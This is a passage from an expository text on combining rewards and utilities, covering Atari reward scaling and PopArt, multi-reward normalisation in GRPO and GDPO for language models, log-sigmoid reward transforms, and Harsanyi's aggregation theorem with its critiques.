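If the episodes all take place, averaging their utilities also assumes that the utility of the whole set is the sum of the utilities of the episodes. Suppose a hospital's chatbot fails in 1% of conversations on average. The failures might be scattered, or there might be a 1% chance each day that a faulty update makes every conversation fail. The average is the same, but staff can cover only for scattered failures. The hospital's preferences therefore fail the coin-flip test, with conversations in place of generators, so its utility for the whole day isn't the sum of its utilities for the conversations.

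### Tasks scored in different units

Episodes of the same task at least share a unit, but different tasks usually don't. Among the Atari games used to test agents, the highest possible scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in VideoPinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). If we average raw scores, gaining 89 points in VideoPinball, a millionth of the maximum, outweighs going from 0 to a perfect score in Surround. Yet the designers of VideoPinball could have divided every score by a million without changing what counts as playing well.

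The units matter because the games must share the limited capacity of a single network. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) explain in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* that games with larger returns cause larger changes to the network, so it learns those games at the expense of the others. The units wouldn't matter if one agent could play every game as well as possible, because that agent would have the highest average in any units.

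*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) handled differences in score scale between games by clipping rewards. During training, every positive reward became 1 and every negative reward became −1, which allowed the same learning rate to work for all seven games. The paper acknowledged that this could hurt performance, since the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

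van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, point out that clipping makes an agent maximise how often it gets rewards instead of their sum. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and eating a dot is worth 10. After clipping, both are worth 1, so two dots beat a ghost. This is worse than choosing the wrong unit, because it changes which strategy is best within the game. Multiplying all of a game's rewards by the same number avoids that problem, and *First return, then explore* (2020) did so for its Atari agents, using a different number for each game.

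Van Hasselt and colleagues' solution was PopArt, which adjusts the scale automatically during training. In the version for several games, PopArt keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns in each game, and the network learns to predict (return − μ)/σ. Whenever μ or σ changes, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay the same. For example, if μ is 100 and σ is 10, a normalised prediction of 2 means a return of 120. If σ then rises to 20, the prediction becomes 1, which still means 120.

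Hessel and colleagues trained each agent on 57 Atari games and scored it on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score. Without PopArt, the median score across games was 59.7% with clipped rewards and 0.3% with the original rewards. With PopArt, the medians were 110.7% and 107.0%, so clipping was almost unnecessary.

### Every normalisation is a choice of weights

Dividing a game's returns by their standard deviation, σ, gives that game a weight of 1/σ. This gives the games a similar influence on learning, which is a sensible aim for a developer who wants one agent to learn them all. But one standard deviation of return in VideoPinball isn't necessarily worth the same as one in Surround. The weights also change during training, because σ depends on how the agent currently plays.

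Other reasonable normalisations give other weights, and these can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose a human scores 100 in one game and 10 in another, and the highest possible scores are 1,000 and 20.

| | First game | Second game | Average after dividing by the human score | Average after dividing by the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 300 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Agent Q | 100 | 16 | 1.3 | 0.45 |

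P wins if we divide by human scores, and Q wins if we divide by the highest possible scores. Both methods are reasonable, but they measure different things. Van Hasselt and colleagues describe normalisation as a way to separate a quantity's natural size from its importance. That is useful, but someone still has to decide how important each game is, because neither method determines it.

### Several rewards for one answer

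The same problem arises in training language models, where developers often want an answer to be correct, short and properly formatted. A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A program or reward model gives each answer a reward.
3. The training code subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
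4. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, with larger changes for larger advantages.

Subtracting the average removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt. With several rewards, developers have usually added them before the third step. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can lose information about how much better one answer is than another. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, even though the second answer is now better in both respects.

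Their alternative, also called GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. Totals of 0 and 2 now give advantages of −1.41 and 1.41. A final step rescales the advantages across all the prompts in a batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

Summing first also lets the reward that varies most dominate, whatever weights the developer chose. *Decomposer* (2026) gives this as a reason for using GDPO to train models that turn music notation into programs. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a small model to use software tools, with a correctness reward that ran from −3 to 3 and a format reward that ran from 0 to 1. GDPO raised the model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%. On mathematics problems, GDPO kept more answers within the length limit on every benchmark,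 but the accuracy results were mixed for the two larger models.

Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO can distinguish answers with equal totals, but it doesn't do so in their example when the rewards have equal weights. Two of the three answers earn only the first reward, and the other earns only the second. The two normalised rewards cancel exactly for each answer, so all three advantages are 0 under GDPO too. This seems fine, since the answers are equally good if the rewards are equally important.

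GDPO changes the relative weights of the rewards in a less obvious way. In a group of 16 answers where 8 are correct and 15 have the right format, the gap after normalisation is about 1.9 between correct and incorrect answers and 4 between good and bad format, because rewards that rarely vary have small standard deviations. If the badly formatted answer is correct, its advantage is about −2.8, while an incorrect answer with good format gets about −0.7, even though their original totals were equal. In another group, where half the answers have the right format and only one is correct, correctness would count for more. The relative weight of the two rewards therefore depends on how hard each one is for the model to earn on a given prompt, which a user would not care about.

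GDPO may still be the better training method, because a model that almost always gets the format right may benefit from a strong push to fix the rare exceptions. But this benefit concerns how fast the model learns, so the developer should still use fixed weights to judge the finished model.

### When changing the weights doesn't help

Liu and colleagues found that weighting rewards often fails to set their priority. They trained a model with one reward for correct answers and another for answers of at most 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how many answers were too long, and the change was clear only at 0.25. The length reward was so much easier to earn that the model optimized for it first even at a reduced weight.

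Changing the length reward worked better than changing its weight. Under the new rule, a short answer earned the reward only if it was correct. With GDPO, accuracy on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers that were too long rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before any of this training, the model scored 55.4%, and 85.6% of its answers were too long.

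This new reward makes correctness and brevity complements, like the tent and its cover. A short correct answer earns 2, a long correct answer earns 1, and an incorrect answer earns 0 whatever its length. No weighted sum of separate rewards for correctness and length gives these values. If a wrong answer is useless at any length, the developer should build that into the reward instead of searching for a weight that has roughly the same effect.

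### Good on every criterion

Adding scores allows a very good result on one criterion to make up for a bad result on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, transform the scores so that their sum favours answers that are good on every criterion. They count an answer as good on a criterion if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r is the answer's score, r_ref is the reference answer's score and σ is the logistic function. They then add the logarithms of these probabilities:

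u = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + log σ(r₂ − r₂,ref) + …

Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so if the judgements on different criteria are independent, u is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on all of them. The table compares two answers using the numbers in Wang and colleagues' example.

| | Chance of beating the first reference | Chance of beating the second reference | Sum of raw scores, measured from the references | Chance of beating both |
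|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced answer | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| Lopsided answer | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

The raw scores tie, but the transformed scores favour the balanced answer. The logarithm in particular suits standard RLHF training, which penalises the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour. If the penalty has a weight of 1, the best chatbot's probability of giving each answer is the original probability times exp(u), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. When u is a log-probability, exp(u) is the probability itself. An answer with an 81% chance of being good on both criteria therefore gets a multiplier 1.8 times as large as an answer with a 45% chance.

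The transformation also gives diminishing returns on each criterion. Suppose one answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. Training on raw scores favours the second by a factor of 10, while training on transformed scores favours it by a factor of only 1.01. People would barely notice the difference between the two answers, and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

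Choosing the reference scores still amounts to choosing weights. A lower reference for helpfulness is easier to beat, so training soon shifts toward harmlessness. Subtracting the reference also removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt, which would otherwise change the result because the logarithm isn't linear.

Wang and colleagues trained a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless, and counted an answer as a success when it beat the original model's median on both. Their method did better than the best weighted sums of raw scores. It also did better when they simply generated up to 191 answers and picked the one with the highest combined score. This suggests the improvement doesn't come only from avoiding the errors caused by training a chatbot too hard on a flawed reward model.

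The independence assumption is questionable because a strict judge may reject an answer on both criteria and a lenient one may accept it on both. If the same 90% of judges approve of the balanced answer on each criterion, its chance of being good on both is 90%, not 81%. A developer can't detect this from separate scores for each criterion and would need to ask the same judges about both.

### Soft minimums

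The log-sigmoid is one of many concave transformations, which give each further gain less value than the one before. If we apply a steep enough concave function to each objective, the sum of the results behaves like a soft minimum. For example, we can replace each score x with −exp(−x) and add the results. The compromise taxi policy from the previous section, which scores 4 for speed and 4 for comfort, then totals −0.04, while a policy that scores 10 and 0 totals −1.00. The compromise wins, which it can't do with any weighted sum of the original scores.

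A soft minimum has an advantage over the strict minimum, because improving the better objective still raises the score. But it requires knowing each objective's zero point as well as its unit, whereas a weighted sum requires only the unit. Adding 3 to every comfort score doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks policies, but in a soft minimum that uses −exp(−x), it reduces the weight on comfort by a factor of about 20.

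We also have to apply the transformation to the total returns, not to the reward at each step, as Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) emphasise for utility functions over several objectives in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a taxi earns 10 for speed and 0 for comfort on the motorway, then 0 for speed and 10 for comfort in town. If the utility function takes the minimum of the two objectives, applying it to the totals gives 10, while applying it at each step and then adding gives 0. The difference is the same as for the cleaning robots, except that here we are combining steps of one journey instead of separate nights.

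### Learned rewards that conflict

So far, each reward has measured something different that people want. Sometimes developers instead have two conflicting estimates of the same person's reward function. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones. The reward learned from what she says subtracts 1 point per dollar and 9 per hour, and the reward learned from her purchases subtracts 9 per dollar and 1 per hour. These numbers are unrealistic, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

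| Flight | Reward learned from what she says | Reward learned from what she buys | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −100 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −70 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −80 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −100 |

Adding the rewards selects the $2 flight. This might be a good compromise if Alice cared about both things equally, but the rewards might conflict because one method misunderstood her. She may have said she wanted a short flight only to sound busy. The choice also depends on arbitrary units, since multiplying the second reward by ten would select the $1 flight. Asking Alice would be better than adding the rewards.

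Bayes' rule doesn't solve the problem either. For each possible reward function, it multiplies together the probabilities of all the pieces of evidence. If one of the methods rests on a false assumption, one piece of evidence may be extremely unlikely under every reward function, and the result can be meaningless.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead keep a range of possible reward functions. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), simulates agents that follow each of the two learned rewards, mixes their behaviour in various proportions, and infers a reward function that explains each mixture. They prove that following any of these reward functions yields at least as much true return as following the worse of the two original rewards. The proof assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that agents choose noisily, according to Boltzmann rationality.

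In a small simulated kitchen, one reward favoured cake and the other favoured toast. Both foods start with dough, so the agent should make dough and then wait for more information. When the toast reward was much larger than the cake reward, MIRD and a variant of it were the least likely of seven methods to ignore the cake, although they sometimes did nothing. If both rewards were wrong and the person wanted pasta, which needs flour instead of dough, basic MIRD would still use up the flour. The variant can avoid this by considering more combinations of the rewards, but it then learns less from what the two rewards agree on.

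### Weights that may change

Even well-chosen weights can go out of date. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyses the downside of building fixed weights into a language model when users may later need different ones.

Suppose a medical chatbot can give two answers. The detailed one scores 0.9 for completeness and 0.5 for clarity, and the simple one scores 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 on completeness and 0.2 on clarity, the detailed answer is worth 0.82 and the simple one 0.58. Strong training on these weights produces a chatbot that almost always gives the detailed answer. If half its users have the opposite weights, that answer is worth 0.58 to them, and the average across all users is 0.70. A system that could still produce both answers, and chose between them after learning the user's weights, would get 0.82 for every user.

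Gans proves that fixing the weights has a disadvantage of this kind whenever the training is strong enough and users may have weights that favour a different answer. The comparison is a little unfair to fixed weights, because it assumes the flexible system finds the best answer for each user without error or extra work. A real system would have to generate several answers, score them and find out what the user wants.

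Gans shows that training on the weights improves the results if the weights won't change and the reward model is accurate. Building in preferences can also help when people find the alternative hard to use. A doctor who gets a probability from a prediction tool must still decide what to do with it, and may ignore it when busy. A tool that already accounts for how harmful each kind of error is gives less information but takes less effort to use. Gans finds it better when the effort saved is worth more than the information lost.

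Vamplew and colleagues recommend a similar division. If the utility function is known and fixed, an agent can learn a single policy. Otherwise, it can learn a set of policies for different trade-offs, and someone can choose among them when the system is in use. For large language models, one proposal is to train a separate copy for each objective and then blend the copies' parameters in the desired proportions. However, most methods for learning several policies are efficient only with a few objectives, typically two to four.

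### When a task average is meaningful

An average over tasks represents someone's preferences if four conditions hold:

- Within each task, equal differences in score matter equally. If they don't, we should convert each episode's score to a utility before averaging.
- We know how much a point on one task is worth in points on another. The reward functions can't tell us this, so it has to come from someone who cares about both tasks.
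- Each task's weight also reflects how often it will come up.
- The value of doing well on one task doesn't depend on how well the system does on the others.

The zero point of each task's reward scale doesn't matter as long as the mix of tasks is fixed. If an agent can choose its own tasks, adding a constant to the reward for one of them may change which tasks it chooses.

Suppose a company wants an assistant to handle billing questions, which make up 90% of requests, and security alerts, which make up the other 10%. A mistake costs $5 on a billing question and $2,000 on a security alert.

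| | Billing accuracy | Security accuracy | Unweighted average | Expected cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 98% | 90% | 94% | $20.09 |
| Model 2 | 90% | 95% | 92.5% | $10.45 |

Model 1 has the better unweighted average, but Model 2 costs the company about half as much. Using money as the common unit works only if the company cares equally about every dollar, which would be false if a few security failures in the same month could bankrupt it.

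The company may not know what a security mistake costs, but it can calculate how high that cost must be for Model 2 to be the better choice. Model 2 loses an extra $0.36 per request on billing and makes 0.005 fewer security mistakes per request, so it is better if a security mistake costs more than $72.

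## Why should a group's utility be a weighted sum of its members' utilities?

A company can decide for itself how many billing mistakes are as bad as one security mistake. But when a choice helps some people and hurts others, each person's preferences rank the options only for that person, and there are many ways to combine these rankings. We could add people's utilities, multiply them, or look only at whoever is worst off. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued that three fairly weak assumptions rule out every method except addition.

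### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about lotteries over a fixed set of outcomes, for a fixed group of people. "The group's preferences" belong to whoever ranks the lotteries on the group's behalf, such as a parent, a parliament or a machine. The assumptions are:

- Each person's preferences between the lotteries satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The group's preferences between the same lotteries satisfy them too.
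- Pareto indifference holds: if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

Now take any von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions U₁, …, Uₙ for the people and W for the group. There are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every lottery p,

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

Here U₁(p) is the first person's expected utility from p, and so on. The constant b doesn't affect the ranking. Pitis (2023) points out in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that the weights are the same in every situation, so the group can't favour one person on Mondays and another on Tuesdays.

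None of the assumptions mentions adding one person's utility to another's. The sum comes from the coin-flip test, with people in place of generators.

### Two presents

An aunt is choosing presents for Ann and Ben, who each care only about their own. For each of them, getting a bicycle is the best outcome, with utility 1, and getting nothing is the worst, with utility 0. Ann finds a book exactly as good as a 50% chance of a bicycle, so the book is worth 0.5 to her. Ben finds a kite exactly as good as a 75% chance of a bicycle, so the kite is worth 0.75 to him. On the aunt's own scale, giving each of them a bicycle is worth 1 and giving them nothing is worth 0. We want to know what giving Ann the book and Ben the kite is worth on that scale.

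1. Apply the coin-flip test to the book and the kite. Each child has a 50% chance of a present in both the both-or-neither flip and the one-or-other flip, and is indifferent between them, so the aunt must be indifferent too. Therefore W(book, kite) = W(book, nothing) + W(nothing, kite).
2. Suppose Ben gets nothing. Ann is indifferent between the book and a 50% chance of a bicycle, and it makes no difference to Ben. The aunt must be indifferent as well, so W(book, nothing) = 0.5 × W(bicycle, nothing).
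3. In the same way, W(nothing, kite) = 0.75 × W(nothing, bicycle).
4. The aunt still has to decide how good it is to give a bicycle to one child and nothing to the other. Suppose she finds a bicycle for Ann alone as good as a 40% chance of bicycles for both. Then it is worth 0.4, and applying step 1 to the two bicycles makes a bicycle for Ben alone worth 0.6.

The book and the kite together are therefore worth 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.65. The aunt was free to choose the 0.4, but that choice determined the rest.

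This argument follows Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. It assumes that any present for Ann can go with any present for Ben. They note that Harsanyi's own proof relied on a similar assumption without stating it, and *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) describes the original proof as mistaken. But the theorem is true even when people have to share a single outcome, such as which film they all watch. The general argument has three steps:

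1. By Pareto indifference, two lotteries that give everyone the same expected utilities are equally good for the group. So the group's utility depends only on the list of individual expected utilities.
2. Tossing a coin between two lotteries gives each person the average of their two expected utilities. It also gives the group the average of its two. So if one list is halfway between two others, the group's utility for it must be halfway too, and the same goes for every other proportion.
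3. A function with this property can't curve. It has to change at a constant rate as each person's utility changes, which makes it a constant plus a weighted sum.

Multiplying utilities fails at the second step. The lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a product of 0, but the list halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), has a product of 0.25.

### Where the weights come from

Pareto indifference allows zero and negative weights. An aunt who disliked Ben could rank presents by Ann's utility minus Ben's and still satisfy all three assumptions. Pitis deliberately keeps this weak condition so that a group can count a sociopath's wishes against an option.

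A stronger condition, called strong Pareto, rules this out. It adds that if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, and someone prefers it, then the group prefers it. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) state in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* that, with strong Pareto, there are positive weights that fit the group's preferences. Other weights may also fit. If Ann and Ben have identical tastes in films, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same ranking as 0.9 and 0.1. The weights are unique only if nobody's utility equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the others'.

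The theorem doesn't determine which weights the aunt should use, or require them to be equal. Even the meaning of "equal" is left open, because the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary. According to *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018), Harsanyi recognised in 1955 that different observers could have different weights. He later proposed choosing each person's scale so that the weights come out equal. We can do that for any positive weights, including those of an aunt who barely cares about Ben, so rescaling doesn't make her treatment of him any fairer.

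In a separate argument, Harsanyi imagines an impartial observer who has an equal chance of becoming each member of the group. The observer's expected utility is then the average of everyone's utilities. But this argument has the same gap, since the average depends on which scale we use for each person. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by assuming impartiality, meaning that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. That assumption makes sense only if we can compare Ann's well-being with Ben's, which is the subject of the next section.

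The theorem is less sensitive to dropping completeness. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon let people and groups leave some pairs of lotteries unranked. A set of utility functions then represents each person's preferences, and a set of weighted sums of those functions represents the group's.

### Does a sum of utilities measure total welfare?

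Utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare, and Harsanyi thought he had found a new argument for this view. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark disagreed, because von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent preferences between lotteries and nothing in the theorem makes them a measure of welfare.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the problem by supposing that everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare.

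| Welfare of Ann and Ben | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 4.47 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

A utilitarian is indifferent between these outcomes, but the sum of utilities is higher for the equal one. The result is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

Weymark added that the sum itself depends on a convention. If Ann's utility is never negative, its square ranks every lottery in the same order, but we can't calculate a lottery's squared utility by averaging the squared utilities of its prizes. If we described people with squared utilities, the group's utility would no longer be a weighted sum of those squared utilities.

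Harsanyi replied that if we use these utilities to stand for people's interests whenever we choose a policy, refusing to call them welfare is a "cumbersome camouflage operation". His reply misses the point, because a utilitarian and a prioritarian can disagree about which outcome is best, and the theorem alone doesn't show which is right.

The theorem still requires attitudes to risk and to inequality to match. In the example, each person would rather have a welfare of 5 for certain (utility 2.24) than a coin flip between 10 and 0 (expected utility 1.58), and the same square root makes the group dislike inequality. If people were neutral about risks to their welfare, an impartial group would have to be neutral about inequality. So anyone who wants a group to avoid inequality more strongly than its members avoid risk must reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

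Utilitarianism follows if we add Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it gives them more expected welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk admit that the hypothesis looks implausible, because it implies that a double-or-nothing bet on your whole welfare is as good as keeping what you have. They suggest defending it indirectly, on the grounds that Harsanyi's assumptions and impartiality together require everyone to have the same attitude to risk, and neutrality is the most natural candidate. But people's attitudes to risk obviously seem to differ, so this requirement is at least as good a reason to doubt the assumptions as to accept the hypothesis.

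Fleurbaey and Mongin have a better reply to Sen. They start with a traditional utilitarian, who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare and has no views about risk. They then suppose that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying the expected-utility axioms and Pareto indifference. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking orders lotteries by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, and this sum must rank riskless outcomes in the same order as total welfare. They prove that, given some conditions on continuity and on how freely people's welfare can vary, this is possible only if each person's utility is a linear function of their welfare.

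Suppose two people's utilities are the square roots of their welfare. Total welfare ranks (5, 5), (10, 0) and (0, 10) as equally good. A weighted sum of the utilities ties the last two only if the weights are equal, and equal weights rank (5, 5) above both. No weights reproduce the ranking by total welfare, so a utilitarian can't meet Harsanyi's conditions when people have square-root utilities.

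Suppose everyone prefers a welfare of 4.5 for certain to a coin flip that leaves everyone at 10 or everyone at 0. A utilitarian who maximises expected total welfare would impose the coin flip on them, because it gives each person an expected welfare of 5. Someone who thinks welfare and utility are different quantities therefore has to say whether a utilitarian should override a unanimous preference about risk.

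Greaves argues in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the dispute is mostly about words. Before decision theory, she suggests, nobody had settled what makes one gain in welfare twice as large as another. "Twice as big" is similarly unclear for boxes, since it could mean twice the length or twice the volume. If so, Harsanyi was proposing a way to make a vague quantity precise, not confusing utility with some other quantity.

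There are other ways to measure the size of welfare gains. One, used in health economics, gives a state of health the value 1/n if n years in it are as good as one year in good health. Another gives an outcome the value 1/n if bringing n people up to it from a neutral state is as good as bringing one person up to a good state. But the first method assumes that welfare adds up over years, and the second that it adds up over people. Harsanyi's method has the advantage of not assuming the conclusion he wanted to prove. This won't persuade Sen, who thought we could judge the size of welfare gains by introspection alone.

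### The fair coin flip

Suppose a hospital has one donated kidney and two patients, Ann and Ben, who need it equally. It can toss a coin or give the kidney to Ann.

| | Ann and Ben if heads | Ann and Ben if tails | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Give it to Ann | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

With equal weights, the hospital should be indifferent between giving Ann the kidney and tossing a coin for it. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives Ben a "fair shake". This preference violates independence. If Ann getting the kidney is exactly as good as Ben getting it, replacing one with the other on tails shouldn't make a lottery better or worse.

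Diamond's view requires giving up more than independence, though. Mongin and Pivato point out that, whichever way the coin lands, the result is just as good as giving the kidney to Ann. So someone who prefers the toss must also reject the principle that two options are equally good overall whenever they are equally good in every possible case, and this principle is much harder to reject than independence.

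Harsanyi replied that groups should meet the same standards of rationality as individuals. Sen noted that this already assumes what those standards are. Harsanyi also argued that the "great lottery of life" had already decided who would be Ann and who would be Ben, so each had an equal chance before the hospital did anything. This seems unconvincing, because a hospital that always gave kidneys to men could make the same argument.

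A better reply is that the table omits the difference between losing a fair draw and never having had a chance. Ben may mind the second more. If having no chance has utility −0.2 for him, giving the kidney straight to Ann totals 0.8, so the coin toss has the higher total and choosing it violates no axiom. This also explains why the hospital shouldn't toss again after the coin lands in Ann's favour, since Ben has had his chance. As with organic unities, however, redescribing outcomes causes problems. "Losing a fair draw" can't be a prize in every lottery, and if we may always add a description like this, the axioms rule out very little.

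Fairness also doesn't always favour randomising. Mongin and Pivato discuss a case in which one option gives Ann 3 and Ben 1 for certain, and the other tosses a coin to decide which of them gets 4 and which gets 0. The toss gives each of them an expected 2, so their prospects are more equal. But it always leaves a gap of 4 between them, compared with 2 under the first option. The total is 4 in every case. A group that departs from the sum for the sake of equality has to decide whether it wants equal chances or equal results.

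### When people disagree about probabilities

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. This is reasonable for coin tosses, but people disagree about the chance of a recession or whether a medicine works. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that the theorem does not extend to such disagreements. Suppose that Ann and Ben each maximise expected utility, with different utility functions and different probabilities, and that they rank at least one pair of options the same way. Then the group cannot both maximise expected utility and satisfy strong Pareto, whatever utility function and probabilities it uses.

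To see why, suppose Ann thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 60% and Ben thinks it is 40%. If we add their expected utilities with equal weights, then what happens in the rain contributes

0.6 × Ann's utility + 0.4 × Ben's utility,

while what happens in dry weather contributes

0.4 × Ann's utility + 0.6 × Ben's utility.

So the group has to care more about Ann when it rains and more about Ben when it doesn't. An expected-utility maximiser can't do this, because it uses the same utility function in every state and weights each outcome's utility only by the probability of the state. If Ann and Ben agreed on the probabilities, we could factor them out and get Harsanyi's sum. If they had the same utility function, we could factor that out instead, and the group's probability would be an average of theirs.

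Economists have tried weakening the expected-utility axioms, but Mongin and Pivato report that the impossibility still holds even if the axioms are replaced with little more than the principle that an option is better if it is better in every state. So the problem seems to be the Pareto condition, which requires the group to respect people's beliefs about facts as well as their preferences, even though those beliefs can be wrong.

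In an example adapted from Mongin and Pivato, two siblings are fighting over a will, and each thinks they have a 60% chance of winning in court. Winning is worth 20, losing is worth −25 because of the legal fees, and settling is worth 0. Each expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 2 from going to court, so both prefer it, and strong Pareto requires the group to prefer it too. But exactly one of them will win, so the total will be −5 whoever wins. Mongin called this spurious unanimity. The siblings agree on going to court only because their disagreements about who will win and who should win cancel out.

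Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed applying the Pareto condition only when people agree on the probabilities of everything that matters to the choice. The condition then doesn't apply to the lawsuit. They proved that, under this restricted condition, the group's utility for outcomes is a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of individual probabilities. Harsanyi's sum therefore holds for outcomes, but not for every uncertain prospect.

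This is a clear improvement, but averaging probabilities can lose information. Suppose Ann and Ben have lost their keys, which have a 49% chance of being in the kitchen, a 49% chance of being in the bedroom and a 2% chance of being in the hall. Ann has searched the bedroom and Ben the kitchen, without telling each other. Each now thinks there is a 96% chance that the keys are in one of those two rooms. They agree on that probability, so the restricted condition applies, and both would rather search those rooms than the hall. Yet anyone who knew about both searches would know that the keys are in the hall. This example is adapted from Mongin and Pivato. It is better for people to share their evidence before their probabilities are combined.

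### A robot with two owners

Nishant Desai, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell took a different approach, called negotiable reinforcement learning. They kept the requirement that a jointly owned machine should serve its owners by their own beliefs, and let the weights change. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for another, with each owner judging by their own beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) shows that a Pareto-optimal policy for two owners maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities at each step, where

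current weight = starting weight × probability that the owner's beliefs gave to what the machine has observed.

So the owner whose beliefs predicted the observations better gains influence. If the owners have the same beliefs, the rule always multiplies their weights by the same number and reduces to Harsanyi's.

Suppose Ann and Ben own a robot that can work for either of them tomorrow or split the day. A full day's work is worth 1 to each of them, half a day is worth 0.6, and no work is worth 0. Ann thinks the chance of rain is 90%, and Ben thinks it is 10%. A robot with fixed equal weights would split the day, because 0.6 + 0.6 is more than 1. But both owners would prefer a deal in which the robot works for Ann if it rains and for Ben if it doesn't, since each expects 0.9 from it instead of 0.6.

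The changing weights produce this deal. If both weights start at 0.5, rain changes Ann's to 0.45 and Ben's to 0.05. Working for Ann all day then scores 0.45, while splitting the day scores 0.30. If the same beliefs applied independently to a second day and it rained again, Ann's weight would be 81 times Ben's.

In effect, the owners have made a bet. Pitis objects that such a bet is worse for the group when the robot has better information than its owners. It might have a good weather forecast showing that Ben will almost certainly lose. Even without a forecast, the deal looks worse than splitting the day, because it gives a total of 1 whatever the true chance of rain, while splitting gives 1.2. Both owners accept the deal only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the weather, so this is another case of spurious unanimity.

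Pitis therefore recommends trying to bring the owners' beliefs together, or evaluating each owner's goals with the machine's own probabilities. Harsanyi's theorem then applies again. (It runs into a separate problem if the owners have different discount factors, which comes up later with adding over time.)

The case for changing weights is that they can help people reach an agreement in the first place. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) emphasises that different beliefs are likely to matter in negotiations. Two countries that don't trust each other's forecasts might share a machine only on terms that each finds attractive by its own forecast. That is a good reason to offer the deal, but it doesn't make the deal good for them. If the countries would accept the machine's forecast, the machine should give it to them before they agree to anything.

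### Averaging the utilities of annotators

Harsanyi's theorem has also reached the literature on RLHF. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, want chatbots to maximise the average utility of the people who use them, and cite the theorem to justify that aim. (How well reward models estimate this average is a question for a later section.)

The doubtful premise is that the utilities are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their utilities are for outcomes that are certain, whereas the theorem is about lotteries. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the unit of utility is set by the noise in people's choices, not by the risks people would take.

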